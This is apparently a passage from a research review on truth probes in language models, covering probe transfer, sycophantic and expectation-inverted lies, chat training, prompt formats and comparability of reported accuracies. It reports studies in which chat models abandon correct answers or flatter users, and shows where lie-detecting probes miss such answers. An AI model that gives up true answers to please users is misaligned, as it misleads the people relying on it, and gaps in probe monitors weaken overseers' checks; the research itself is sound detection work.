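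Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct changed its answer to suit the user only 8.5% of the time, and less often when it had been confident. These new answers may not be lies, because all the users were experts and the model may have changed its view after treating their opinion as evidence. If so, a truth probe that scored the new answer as true would be correct about what the model currently represents. The results were similar when the researchers kept only cases in which the model had been confident at first, or only cases in which it had been right, but neither filter rules out a change of view.

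The last dataset tests whether a probe tracks literal truth or what the user expects. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement follows. A false statement is what the user asked for, so it counts as honest, while a true statement counts as a lie. Ying and colleagues call this expectation-inverted lying.

### Where the probes transfer

The main experiments used logistic regression at layer 33 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies.

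A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. This is partly because false statements counted as honest in its training data, so it learned to give them high scores. If it had tracked only literal truth, its AUROC on ordinary statements would have been near 0. The actual score suggests that it partly tracked literal truth in reverse, along with something else. Reversing its output would give an AUROC of about 0.72.

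One probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best single-dataset probe. So one direction can separate honest from dishonest answers across all these cases, but the failures above show that training on ordinary facts alone isn't enough to find it. Someone who didn't think to include sycophantic lies in the training data would probably end up with a probe that misses them.

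But the joint probe's success doesn't show that the model has a single notion of truth, because the probe could be adding together several narrower directions, such as one for facts and one for sycophancy. Ying and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for the results of a steering experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along directions specific to one dataset increased the correct answer's log-probability advantage over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, but they suggest that a direction that detects falsehoods well may be poor at preventing them.

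### Comparing two probe directions

The usual way to compare two probes is the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular. Ying and colleagues found that the similarity was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs where transfer was excellent. For example, a probe trained on definitional truths reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones.

They used a version that takes into account how much the hidden states vary in each direction. For probe directions $w_A$ and $w_B$, it is

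$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data's hidden states. Suppose the hidden states have two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 1. If $w_A = (1, 3)$ and $w_B = (1, -3)$, the plain cosine is (1 − 9) / 10, or −0.8, so the probes seem almost opposite. The weighted version is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9), or 0.83. The probes disagree only about the second number, which barely varies and so has little effect on their scores.

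The formula is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe's score is $w^{\top}h$, so the numerator is the covariance of the two scores and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. If $w_B$ separates true statements from false ones and $w_A$ gives almost the same scores, $w_A$ must separate them too.

This is why the weighted cosine predicts transfer so well. Across pairs of datasets, a straight line based on it explained 98% of the variation in AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The hidden states had 8,192 numbers but varied mainly along fewer than 100 or 200 directions, so the plain cosine was mostly comparing parts of the probes that hardly affected their output. The weighted cosine is less useful for forecasting whether a probe will work on a new kind of lie, because $w_B$ has to be trained on labelled examples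 of that lie, and researchers could use those examples to test the first probe directly.

### Base and chat models under social pressure

Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements in base and chat models, then tested them on sycophantic lies. AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base model to 0.62 in the chat model for Llama 70B, and from 0.74 to 0.59 for Llama 8B. Probes trained on sycophancy also transferred worse to the other kinds of truth in the chat models, and the weighted cosine between the probes was lower.

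*The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) found similarly weak detection with a different method, which compares a truth probe's output with the explanation a model writes. The method's AUROC for detecting sycophancy was 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.55 in the chat model Qwen3-1.7B, but 0.73 in Gemma-2B-IT.

The pattern was less robust in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, where the base version had the advantage only when Ying and colleagues made the penalty on large probe weights 10,000 times stronger than in their main experiments. A result that depends on this setting is weaker evidence of a general effect of chat training, although the stronger penalty may well give a better estimate, because it makes a probe rely less on directions in which the hidden states barely vary.

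These results are compatible with those of Du and colleagues. Suppose that, in a base model, the difference between a true and a false plain statement is (1, 0), and the difference between an honest and a sycophantic answer is (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) detects both. If chat training leaves the first difference unchanged but changes the second to (0.2, 1), the old probe works equally well on plain statements but loses most of its signal on sycophantic answers.

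### Does this explain why chat models are sycophantic?

Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. If so, chat training should increase sycophancy in the models where it separates the two directions, and undoing the separation should reduce sycophancy. Later studies cast doubt on the first prediction, and the second is untested.

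It isn't clear that chat models are more sycophantic than base models in the way the dataset measures. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three model families at each stage of training. The scores below are percentages for the base model, the model after supervised finetuning and the final model, in that order.

| Behaviour | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
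|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 65.9 → 53.4 → 42.6 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 67.9 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.7 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 93.5 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.5 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 86.8 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 74.0 |

Chat training increased flattery and agreement with opinions in all three families, but it reduced the rate at which models abandoned correct answers. Base models often write malformed replies, which makes their scores less certain. Still, the sycophantic lies in the probing study were changed factual answers, and the table shows no increase in that behaviour.

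Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a reason for some of the disagreement. They point out that whether a model changes its answer depends both on how strongly the user's claim moves it and on how firmly it held the answer. Let $\hat a$ be the model's original answer and $x$ the wrong answer the user suggests. The model's lead before the suggestion, and the push the suggestion gives it, are

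$$\text{gap}_0=\log p_0(\hat a)-\log p_0(x),\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap}_0-\text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

where $\text{gap}_{\text{after}}$ is the same difference after the suggestion. The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A model that gives its answer a probability of 0.5 and the alternative 0.2 has a lead of about 0.9. One that gives them 0.95 and 0.01 has a lead of about 4.6. A push of 2 changes the first model's answer but not the second's, even though it moved both by the same amount.

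In 13 base and post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Yao and colleagues found that favouring reliable sources and giving in to a user's objections had different origins. When the claim came before the question, even the base models gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Post-training often strengthened such preferences, but it also made the models' answers firmer, so they changed less often. When the user objected after the model had answered, the base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained model abandoned its answers more often than its base model did.

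Ying and colleagues' sycophancy dataset is of the first type, because the expert's opinion comes with the question. If base models already defer to such opinions, a change during chat training can't be the main reason for that behaviour. Such a change could still contribute to giving in during a conversation, but the dataset contains no examples of that.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave base and chat models identical prompts containing misleading cues, such as a user's suggested answer or an irrelevant fact. In four of five model families, the base model switched to the wrong answer less than 4% as often as the chat model. This result fits the proposed explanation better and is hard to reconcile with the results of Yao and colleagues.

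But in the fifth family, Qwen2.5-7B, the base model switched about 5,580 times and the chat model about 3,680 times, so chat training reduced this behaviour by about a third. This is the opposite of what the explanation predicts, because Ying and colleagues found, at the stronger penalty, that chat training had moved sycophancy away from other kinds of truth in this model. However, the counts cover seven kinds of cue, so they aren't a pure measure of sycophancy.

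Training data is another possible explanation. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B gave up a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% after supervised finetuning to 32% after preference tuning, although the preference data contained no overt examples of sycophancy. In much of that data, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the preferred responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected responses. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic, and OLMo seems to have learned this difference from their responses. Training OLMo on this part of the data alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses lowered it to 0.6%.

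Preference data doesn't always cause sycophancy. Blank and colleagues found that the official preference tuning slightly reduced it in Tülu 3. The two explanations could also both be right, since the data could make a model sycophantic by changing how it represents truth. Researchers could test this by training truth probes on the normal and swapped versions of OLMo and comparing how well they detect sycophantic answers. If the probes do much worse only in the normal version, that would support this combined explanation. If they do equally badly in both, the change in the hidden states is probably a side effect of post-training.

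Steering experiments haven't settled the matter either. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that adding a direction for sycophantic agreement made three chat models more sycophantic without affecting genuine agreement. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) found that such a direction can control sycophancy but accounts for only part of the sycophancy that arises naturally. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which steering succeeded in a few attention heads but failed with probe directions from the hidden states. These experiments all move a model along a sycophancy direction, but the explanation concerns the angle between that direction and the one for factual truth, which none of them changes.

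### Asking the model whether a statement is true

A prompt can change truth directions without any social pressure. Poulis and colleagues trained separate probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bare statements and on the same statements in a prompt that began "Is the following correct?" and ended "Answer:". For simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular in many layers. But probes trained with differently worded instructions pointed in similar directions.

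The plain cosine may exaggerate this change, since two probes can be nearly perpendicular and still give almost the same scores. Transfer between prompt formats is better evidence. When Poulis and colleagues applied the probes for bare statements to the prompts with instructions, performance on simple and negated facts fell sharply in some layers but not in others. It fell more consistently on statements that required counting. So the instruction affects whether a probe works, but the effect depends on the layer and the task.

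Several controls help identify the cause of the change in direction. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Removing the word "Answer" brought the direction back close to the one for bare statements, even though the prompt still asked whether the statement was correct. Putting a nonsense sentence before the statement and "Answer:" after it also changed the direction, but less than the real instruction did.

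The instruction therefore has its full effect only when the probe reads a point where the model is about to answer. This makes sense because a decoder at the end of a bare statement is predicting how the text continues, and the statement's truth is only one of many things that might help. After "Answer:", the model has to produce a judgment, so the probe may be reading the upcoming answer, which is usually related to truth but can differ from it.

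Instructions can also make probes more general. At layer 25, a probe trained on arithmetic with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred poorly to bare factual statements. With instructions, its average AUROC on them was 0.96. This may be because judgments about arithmetic and geography both lead to the same kind of answer. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly when probes trained on counting were tested on simple facts, so the benefit varies by model family.

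Even with the instructions, probes trained on one-step arithmetic still did much worse on calculations with two or three steps. Arithmetic also became readable later in the network than simple facts did, so a layer that works for facts may be too early for problems that take some working out, regardless of the prompt.

### When the lie isn't at the end

Real conversations often continue after a false statement. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested whether probes still work when this happens. They put 5,202 true and false statements on six topics into three kinds of short conversation, each ending with the assistant making the claim, then lengthened the conversations by adding small talk after it. The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and the probes used activations from the last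 token.

Probes trained on bare statements worked quite well on short conversations but very poorly on longer ones. Training on short conversations instead didn't solve the problem. A probe that seems to work on conversations could therefore still miss a lie told one or two messages before the end.

The models hadn't necessarily lost the information. Because a decoder processes text from left to right, the hidden states over the false claim should be the same in the short and long versions. Only the token that the probe reads has changed. By the end of the small talk, whether an earlier claim was true is of little use for predicting the next token, so the model may not represent it there. Probing the tokens of the claim itself should avoid the problem, at least when the researcher knows where the claim is. Ying and colleagues came closer to this by averaging over the assistant's reply.

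Ichmoukhamedov and Martens found another remedy. They ended every conversation, in both training and testing, with a fixed instruction to consider whether the conversation contained truths or lies. This greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations. A control instruction to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit came from ending every text in the same way and the rest from asking about truth. The remedy slightly reduced accuracy in some tests between the short formats.

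The study has two limits that matter for practical use. The researchers wrote the conversations themselves, so the probes detected false claims rather than a model's decision to lie. They also centred the hidden states separately for each topic and format. Someone monitoring a single conversation couldn't do that and would need another way to set the probe's threshold.

### Separating chat training from the chat template

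Chat models normally receive text inside a chat template, which uses special markers to show where each turn begins and ends. Researchers often give the base model bare statements and the chat model the same statements inside its template, because this is how each is normally used. If the probe results differ, the cause could be the weights, the template or both. This is a serious problem because adding even one question to the prompt can change a truth direction.

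The solution is to run both models in both formats. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) used this design to study how models predict decisions, and it would work equally well for truth probes. Suppose the AUROCs were as follows (the numbers are made up):

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Chat model | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The usual comparison is between 0.90 and 0.70, which suggests that chat training reduced the AUROC by 0.20. But the total can be split into

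$$\underbrace{(0.85-0.90)}_{\text{weights, plain text}}+\underbrace{(0.70-0.85)}_{\text{template, chat model}}=-0.05-0.15=-0.20$$

On plain text, changing the weights accounts for only a quarter of the drop. Inside the template, the same change lowers the result from 0.80 to 0.70. The effect of chat training therefore depends on the format, so a single number for it would be misleading.

The base model's score inside the chat template can be hard to interpret. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B wrote gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. A poor probe result in such a model might only mean that the format is unfamiliar. But *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) notes that using plain text for both base and instruction-tuned models could put the instruction-tuned ones at a disadvantage, because they were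 trained on a different format.

These problems don't always have a large effect. Yao and colleagues ran all their models in both formats and found that the template neither created nor removed deference to a claim in the prompt. In most base models, it changed the median lead of the model's answer by less than 0.5. The exception was Llama 3.1, where the lead fell by up to 1.3. In one base model, they also labelled the turns with the words "User" and "Assistant", which avoids unfamiliar markers. This changed whether the model deferred more to the user or to a professor, so a plain-text conversation can't simply replace the template.

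Those tests measured the models' answers, and a probe may be more sensitive to format because it uses the hidden states directly. The safest input for a truth probe is the average of the hidden states over the statement's words, which are the same in all four conditions. This average excludes the hidden states at the template markers, although the markers can still affect the others through attention. Researchers should also train a probe in one format and test it in the other within the same model. If the probe fails that test, its failure on another model can't be attributed to chat training alone.

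Sycophantic answers complicate the comparison further because the base and chat models may give different ones. Ying and colleagues drew their examples from a model's own answers. If they did this separately for each model, the two probes used different questions as well as different model weights. If they used the chat model's answers for both, the base model was processing text it hadn't generated, so its hidden states couldn't show it lying.

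Gupta and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by giving both models the same prompts and labelling them by the chat model's behaviour. They then trained a probe on the base model to identify the prompts on which the chat model had given in. Because the chat model might simply have given in on harder questions, they repeated the test without the misleading cue. In the four families where the base model rarely gave in, the cue raised the probe's AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.09 on average. When the cue was a user's suggested answer, however, the rise was 0.17, so the base models represented something about that kind of pressure.

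The same approach would improve the comparison for truth probes. Giving both models the same honest and sycophantic answers, in both formats, would show how chat training changes the representation of a given text. A second test on each model's own answers would be closer to detecting real lies, but it should use only questions where both models changed a correct answer.

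## Can reported probe accuracies be compared across papers?

Reported probe accuracies can rarely be compared across papers. A probe's score depends on the statements, the metric, the token and layer probed, and how the researchers split their data, and these are almost never all the same in two papers. The wording of the statements also strongly affects some scores, and a probe that does well on simple statements can do little better than guessing on harder ones.

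### Headline figures side by side

The table below includes two studies not yet discussed in this report. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis et al., 2025) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's early experiment on simple statements from six topics. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim et al., 2025) used the same statements, called the True-False dataset, to test how rewording affects probes.

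| Model | Score | Dataset | Labels used | Token and layer | New topics in the test? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Encoder** | | | | | | |
| BERT | 54% accuracy | True-False | Yes | Not given in the main text | Yes | Servedio and colleagues |
| **Task-finetuned** | | | | | | |
| DeBERTa with MNLI | 78.5% accuracy | Ten mixed datasets | No | Last token, last layer | No | Burns and colleagues |
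| UnifiedQA | 82.1% accuracy | Ten mixed datasets | No | Last token, encoder's last layer | No | Burns and colleagues |
| **Base decoder** | | | | | | |
| GPT-J | 61.7% accuracy | Ten mixed datasets | No | Last token, last layer | No | Burns and colleagues |
| OPT-6.7B | 71% accuracy | True-False | Yes | Last token, layer 20 | Yes | Servedio and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 83% accuracy | True-False | Yes | Last token, layer 16 | Yes | Servedio and colleagues |
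| Llama 2 13B | 97% accuracy | Trained on number comparisons, tested on Spanish vocabulary | Yes | Full stop, layer 15 | Yes | Marks and Tegmark, as given in *How High Is 0.6?* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.5% accuracy | Six topics of simple statements | Yes | Last token, layer 12 | Yes | Du and colleagues |
| **Chat decoder** | | | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 92.7% accuracy | Six topics of simple statements | Yes | Last token, layer 12 | Yes | Du and colleagues |
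| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.96 AUROC | True-False | Yes | Last token, best of six layers | No | Haller and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | 0.69 AUROC | ARC science questions | Yes, for 50 questions | Last token, about 65% of the way through | No | *Correctness Is a Direction* |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | About 0.55 AUROC | Trained on ordinary statements, tested on sycophantic lies | Yes | Average over the reply, layer 33 | Yes | Ying and colleagues |

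The chat models' AUROCs range from about 0.55 to 0.96. The largest model scored lowest, but its test was also by far the hardest.

The most closely matched pair is Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version in the study by Du and colleagues. The statements, token, layer and type of probe are the same for both models, so the 3.2-point difference in accuracy probably comes from post-training.

OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B are the most closely matched pair from different families. They are similar in size, both have 32 layers, and Servedio and colleagues tested them with the same statements and the same kind of probe. But the table shows each model's accuracy at its own best layer. When both models are probed at the same layer, Llama 2's accuracy is 17 points higher at layer 16 and 9 points higher at layer 20.

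BERT was tested with the same statements and probe as the two decoders and scored 54%, only slightly better than guessing. Comparing this with DeBERTa's 78.5% doesn't isolate the effect of finetuning, because the two rows also differ in test questions, probing method and model. BERT is much smaller than the two decoders, so its low score doesn't show that encoders in general lack truth-related information.

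The three rows from Burns and colleagues use the same questions and method, but the models differ in size and training. Sadiekh and colleagues also ran one method on encoders and decoders, but with different tokens and with labels for harm rather than truth.

### What a raw accuracy leaves out

Two rows of the table use the True-False dataset with similar-sized Llama models, yet one gives 83% and the other 0.96. Part of this gap is only a difference in metric. As with the rotated probes earlier, suppose that the scores for true and false statements follow bell curves whose centres are $d'$ widths apart. The best possible accuracy is then

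$$\text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

By the earlier formula, an AUROC of 0.96 corresponds to a $d'$ of about 2.5 and an accuracy of about 89%. Converting the score to accuracy therefore removes roughly half of the apparent 13-point gap.

The remaining six points could come from the newer model or from how the researchers divided the data. Servedio and colleagues trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Haller and colleagues mixed the topics before dividing the statements, so they trained their probes on examples of every topic.

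Accuracy also depends on the threshold. Azaria and Mitchell's second dataset contains 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7B. In the repeat of their experiment on this dataset, a last-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.77 but an accuracy of only 64%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to an average of about 0.89 increased the accuracy to 73%, with no change to the model or the probe's direction.

Comparisons between scores also need to account for what guessing would score. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction from *Correctness Is a Direction* picks the right answer to an ARC question 61.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four answers. Its AUROC for judging answers one at a time is 0.693, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The first score is lower, but it is 48% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, while the second is 39% of the way.

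### How much does the wording give away?

Even when papers use the same metric and split, a probe can score well because the text itself reveals the label. *How High Is 0.6?* measures this by computing a floor. It trains simple classifiers on the same training data as the probe, using counts of the single words, pairs of words and runs of two to four characters in each statement. The classifiers don't use a language model. The one that does best on a separate validation set provides the floor.

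The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For Marks and Tegmark's statements, the study sets the ceiling to 1, because knowledge of the world settles whether each statement is true.

Most of the floors are close to 0.5. The floor is 0.46 for cities, which suggests that Marks and Tegmark prevented country names from revealing which statements are true. It is 0.53 for statements about companies and 0.62 for a collection of common claims. But the floor is 0.99 for "larger than" statements and 0.97 for "smaller than" ones. A classifier can learn that a sentence beginning with "Ninety" is usually true if it continues "is larger than", so a high probe score on these statements shows almost nothing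 about the language model.

Testing on a different kind of statement is more informative. The table compares floors with Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes.

| Training → test statements | Floor | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of number comparison → Spanish vocabulary | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Plain and negated cities → negated Spanish vocabulary | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
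| Plain cities → negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" → "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the share of headroom recovered is

$$\frac{0.97-0.49}{1-0.49}=\frac{0.48}{0.51}\approx 0.94$$

A probe trained and tested on "smaller than" statements could also score 0.97, but the floor for those statements is 0.97, so the probe would do no better than the floor.

The last two floors are below chance because the labels flip between training and testing. The negated dataset repeats every city statement with "not" added, so a classifier that has memorised "Paris" and "France" as a true combination will label "The city of Paris is not in France" as true. In the number comparisons, the classifier gets every statement wrong, because any two numbers that make a "larger than" statement true make the same statement with "smaller than" false.

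The headroom formula does not work in these cases. By that formula, the 70-billion-parameter model would recover 3% of the headroom on negated cities, although its probe did worse than guessing. *How High Is 0.6?* compares the raw scores instead. The smaller model leads by 38 points on negated cities, but the larger one leads by 48 points on "smaller than" statements, so ranking models by a single test can easily be misleading.

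The shares are approximate even where the formula works. A better text classifier could raise the floor, which would lower the shares, and a ceiling below 1 would raise them.

Comparisons also depend on the choice of ceiling. CCS on UnifiedQA recovers 81% of the distance from guessing to the supervised ceiling that Burns and colleagues used, but 64% of the distance from guessing to perfect accuracy. Both figures use guessing as the floor, which is probably too low for film reviews, where words such as "loved" reveal the sentiment.

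A probe can score lower on a new dataset even when the model represents the relevant information just as well. *How High Is 0.6?* shows this in small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies, a task for which the exact floor and ceiling of the probe's score are known. On unfamiliar data, the share of variation that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information. The probe's score was 78% of the way from floor to ceiling on the original data and 82% on the new data.

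### What happens when statements become less familiar?

Haller and colleagues tested ten decoder models from four families (Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo and OLMo 2). They used the True-False statements and three question-answering datasets (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA). They also made versions of each dataset with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or negation, and versions translated into French or Spanish.

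They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model finds the text hard to predict:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $u_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens. For OLMo, whose training text is public, statements with higher perplexity also tended to contain phrases rarer in that text.

The researchers then measured how well three methods separated true from false: a neural network probe, a linear probe, and the model's own choice between "correct" and "incorrect" after six examples. They retrained both probes on every reworded version, so training only on the original wording can't explain a drop in performance.

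All three methods started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the True-False statements in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and their AUROC fell as perplexity rose. The next table gives the slope of AUROC against perplexity on that dataset. More negative slopes mean a faster decline.

| Model | Neural network probe | Linear probe | Model's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
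| Gemma 3 12B Instruct | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 7B base | −1.45 | −0.79 | −0.07 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.84 | −0.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | −0.68 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 2 13B Instruct | −0.62 | −0.69 | −0.70 |

The slopes clearly differ by family. Gemma has the flattest, and the first OLMo models have some of the steepest. But a slope is a drop in AUROC divided by a rise in perplexity, and the same typos may raise perplexity more in one model than in another. Suppose AUROC falls from 0.96 to 0.76 in two models, while perplexity rises by 20 in the first and by 200 in the second. The first slope is ten times as steep, although AUROC fell by the same amount in both models.

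Some of the apparent robustness may also come from probes that never worked. For Gemma's linear probes, the slope is 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 in seven of the eight results across the four datasets. A probe that scored 0.5 on every version would produce exactly this result. Haller and colleagues similarly left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUROC started at 0.59 and had little room to fall.

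The two OLMo 7B models are a fairer comparison because one is the base version of the other. Their probe slopes are almost the same, so post-training seems to have made little difference to how quickly the probes got worse. The effect of size is harder to judge because, within Llama, the 70-billion-parameter model has the steepest slope for both probes but the flattest for the model's own choice.

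Haller and colleagues conclude that how models represent truth depends on a statement's superficial resemblance to their training text. The results fit that conclusion, but the highest achievable accuracy may also have fallen, because five random typos can make a short sentence unreadable or even change the fact it states. The researchers also chose each probe's layer using the original statements, so a probe would miss information that had moved to another layer.

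Two kinds of rewording didn't follow the general pattern. Translation reduced the AUROC without measurably raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity, as measured by perplexity, can't be the whole explanation. Negation had no effect on either probe's AUROC. Because the researchers retrained the probes on negated statements, this supports the view that earlier probes failed with "not" because of their training data and not because the models lacked the information.

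### What happens when the falsehoods are plausible?

Many false statements in the True-False dataset are absurd, such as the claim that zebras move by flying. Servedio and colleagues built a harder dataset for each model. They kept a fact only if the true sentence had one of the lowest perplexities among its possible versions, which suggests that the model had learned the fact. They then picked a false version with a perplexity less than 10% above the true sentence's.

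Their last test used the models' own answers to TriviaQA questions. Each model answered every question ten times, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers. The researchers kept the questions that a model got right about half the time, which gave them true and false answers to the same question. The table shows the accuracy at each model's best layer.

| Test statements | Llama 2 7B (%) | OPT-6.7B (%) | Gap (points) |
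|---|---|---|---|
| Original True-False | 82.8 | 71.1 | 11.7 |
| Plausible falsehoods, with the probe trained on the original statements | 74.5 | 64.8 | 9.7 |
| The model's own TriviaQA answers, with the probe trained on other such answers | 59.4 | 58.3 | 1.1 |

The probes still worked on plausible falsehoods, though less well. Retraining them on the new statements made little difference, with accuracies of 76.9% for Llama 2 and 64.0% for OPT. On the models' own answers, the probes did only slightly better than guessing.

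Llama 2 lost 23 points between the first test and the last, and OPT lost 13. Llama 2's clear lead on simple statements almost disappeared on the answers that a practical error detector would have to judge. But the last row isn't a direct comparison, because the two models wrote different answers and the researchers kept different questions for each.

That test is also hard by design. A model that gets a question right half the time may not consistently represent one answer as correct, so a probe may have little to detect. The result is good evidence that a score on simple statements overstates how well a probe will detect errors on questions the model answers inconsistently, but weaker evidence about false statements that the model internally represents as false.

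The best layer to probe depended on the dataset. For OPT-6.7B, layer 20 did best on the True-False statements, at 71%, while the last layer reached 64%. On the 245 sentences that OPT generated, the last layers did best, and layer 20 reached 60%. A paper that picks a layer on one dataset and uses it on another could therefore underestimate how well probes work on that model.

### Is there one direction for every kind of correctness?

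Probes trained on one task often fail on another, even within the same model. According to *Correctness Is a Direction*, Orgad and colleagues (2024) found that probes transfer between tasks that need similar skills but not between very different ones, and concluded that models represent several kinds of truthfulness.

*Correctness Is a Direction* built separate directions for ARC science questions, MMLU biology questions and TruthfulQA in five chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the two Llama models and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine similarity between any two directions was below 0.16 in absolute value. In Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, the similarities were as high as about 0.3.

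The study then used the ARC direction on other tasks. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

| Test | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a natural continuation) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
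| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The ARC direction helps with other factual questions but makes the models worse at HellaSwag, and it gives only a small part of the improvement available on TruthfulQA.

The study's own results don't fit well with its claim that the angles between the directions explain this pattern. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ARC and biology directions are nearly perpendicular, yet the ARC direction raises biology accuracy by 20 points. Ying and colleagues also found that the plain cosine can be near zero for probes that transfer almost perfectly. The transfer results are better evidence of task-specific directions than the angles are, though the wording of TruthfulQA's answers may explain part of its large gain.

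These differences matter for ranking models. With a separate direction for each task, Qwen2.5-7B scores 80.0% on ARC and Llama 3.1 8B scores 59.0%. Someone who saw only these results would think that correctness was much easier to read in Qwen, but the two models are about equal on TruthfulQA, where Qwen scores 81.2% and Llama scores 80.4%.

A model can also have one direction that works for many tasks, such as the joint probe's direction in the study by Ying and colleagues. But a probe trained on one task may not learn it, so its score is weak evidence about other tasks.

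### What must a fair comparison hold fixed?

The experiment proposed earlier for matched encoders and decoders meets several requirements, such as using only facts that both models know. Filtering facts separately for each model, as Servedio and colleagues did, gives each model a different test. Facts that both models know will tend to be easy, so the shared set should include plausible falsehoods to keep the scores from all being close to 100%.

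The labels, prompt format, training and test topics, metric and rule for setting a threshold should also match. Models differ in depth and in where they represent truth, so researchers should use the same rule for choosing a layer rather than the same layer number. Reporting results for every layer would let readers check whether the ranking depends on the choice of layer.

Some differences between models affect the probe. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B but 1,536 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a probe on the Llama model has more ways to fit its training data. Hidden states can also differ in scale, and then the same penalty on large weights restricts one probe more than the other. Researchers can rescale the hidden states and choose the penalty for each model on the validation set. They can also repeat the test after reducing both models' hidden states to the same number of dimensions.

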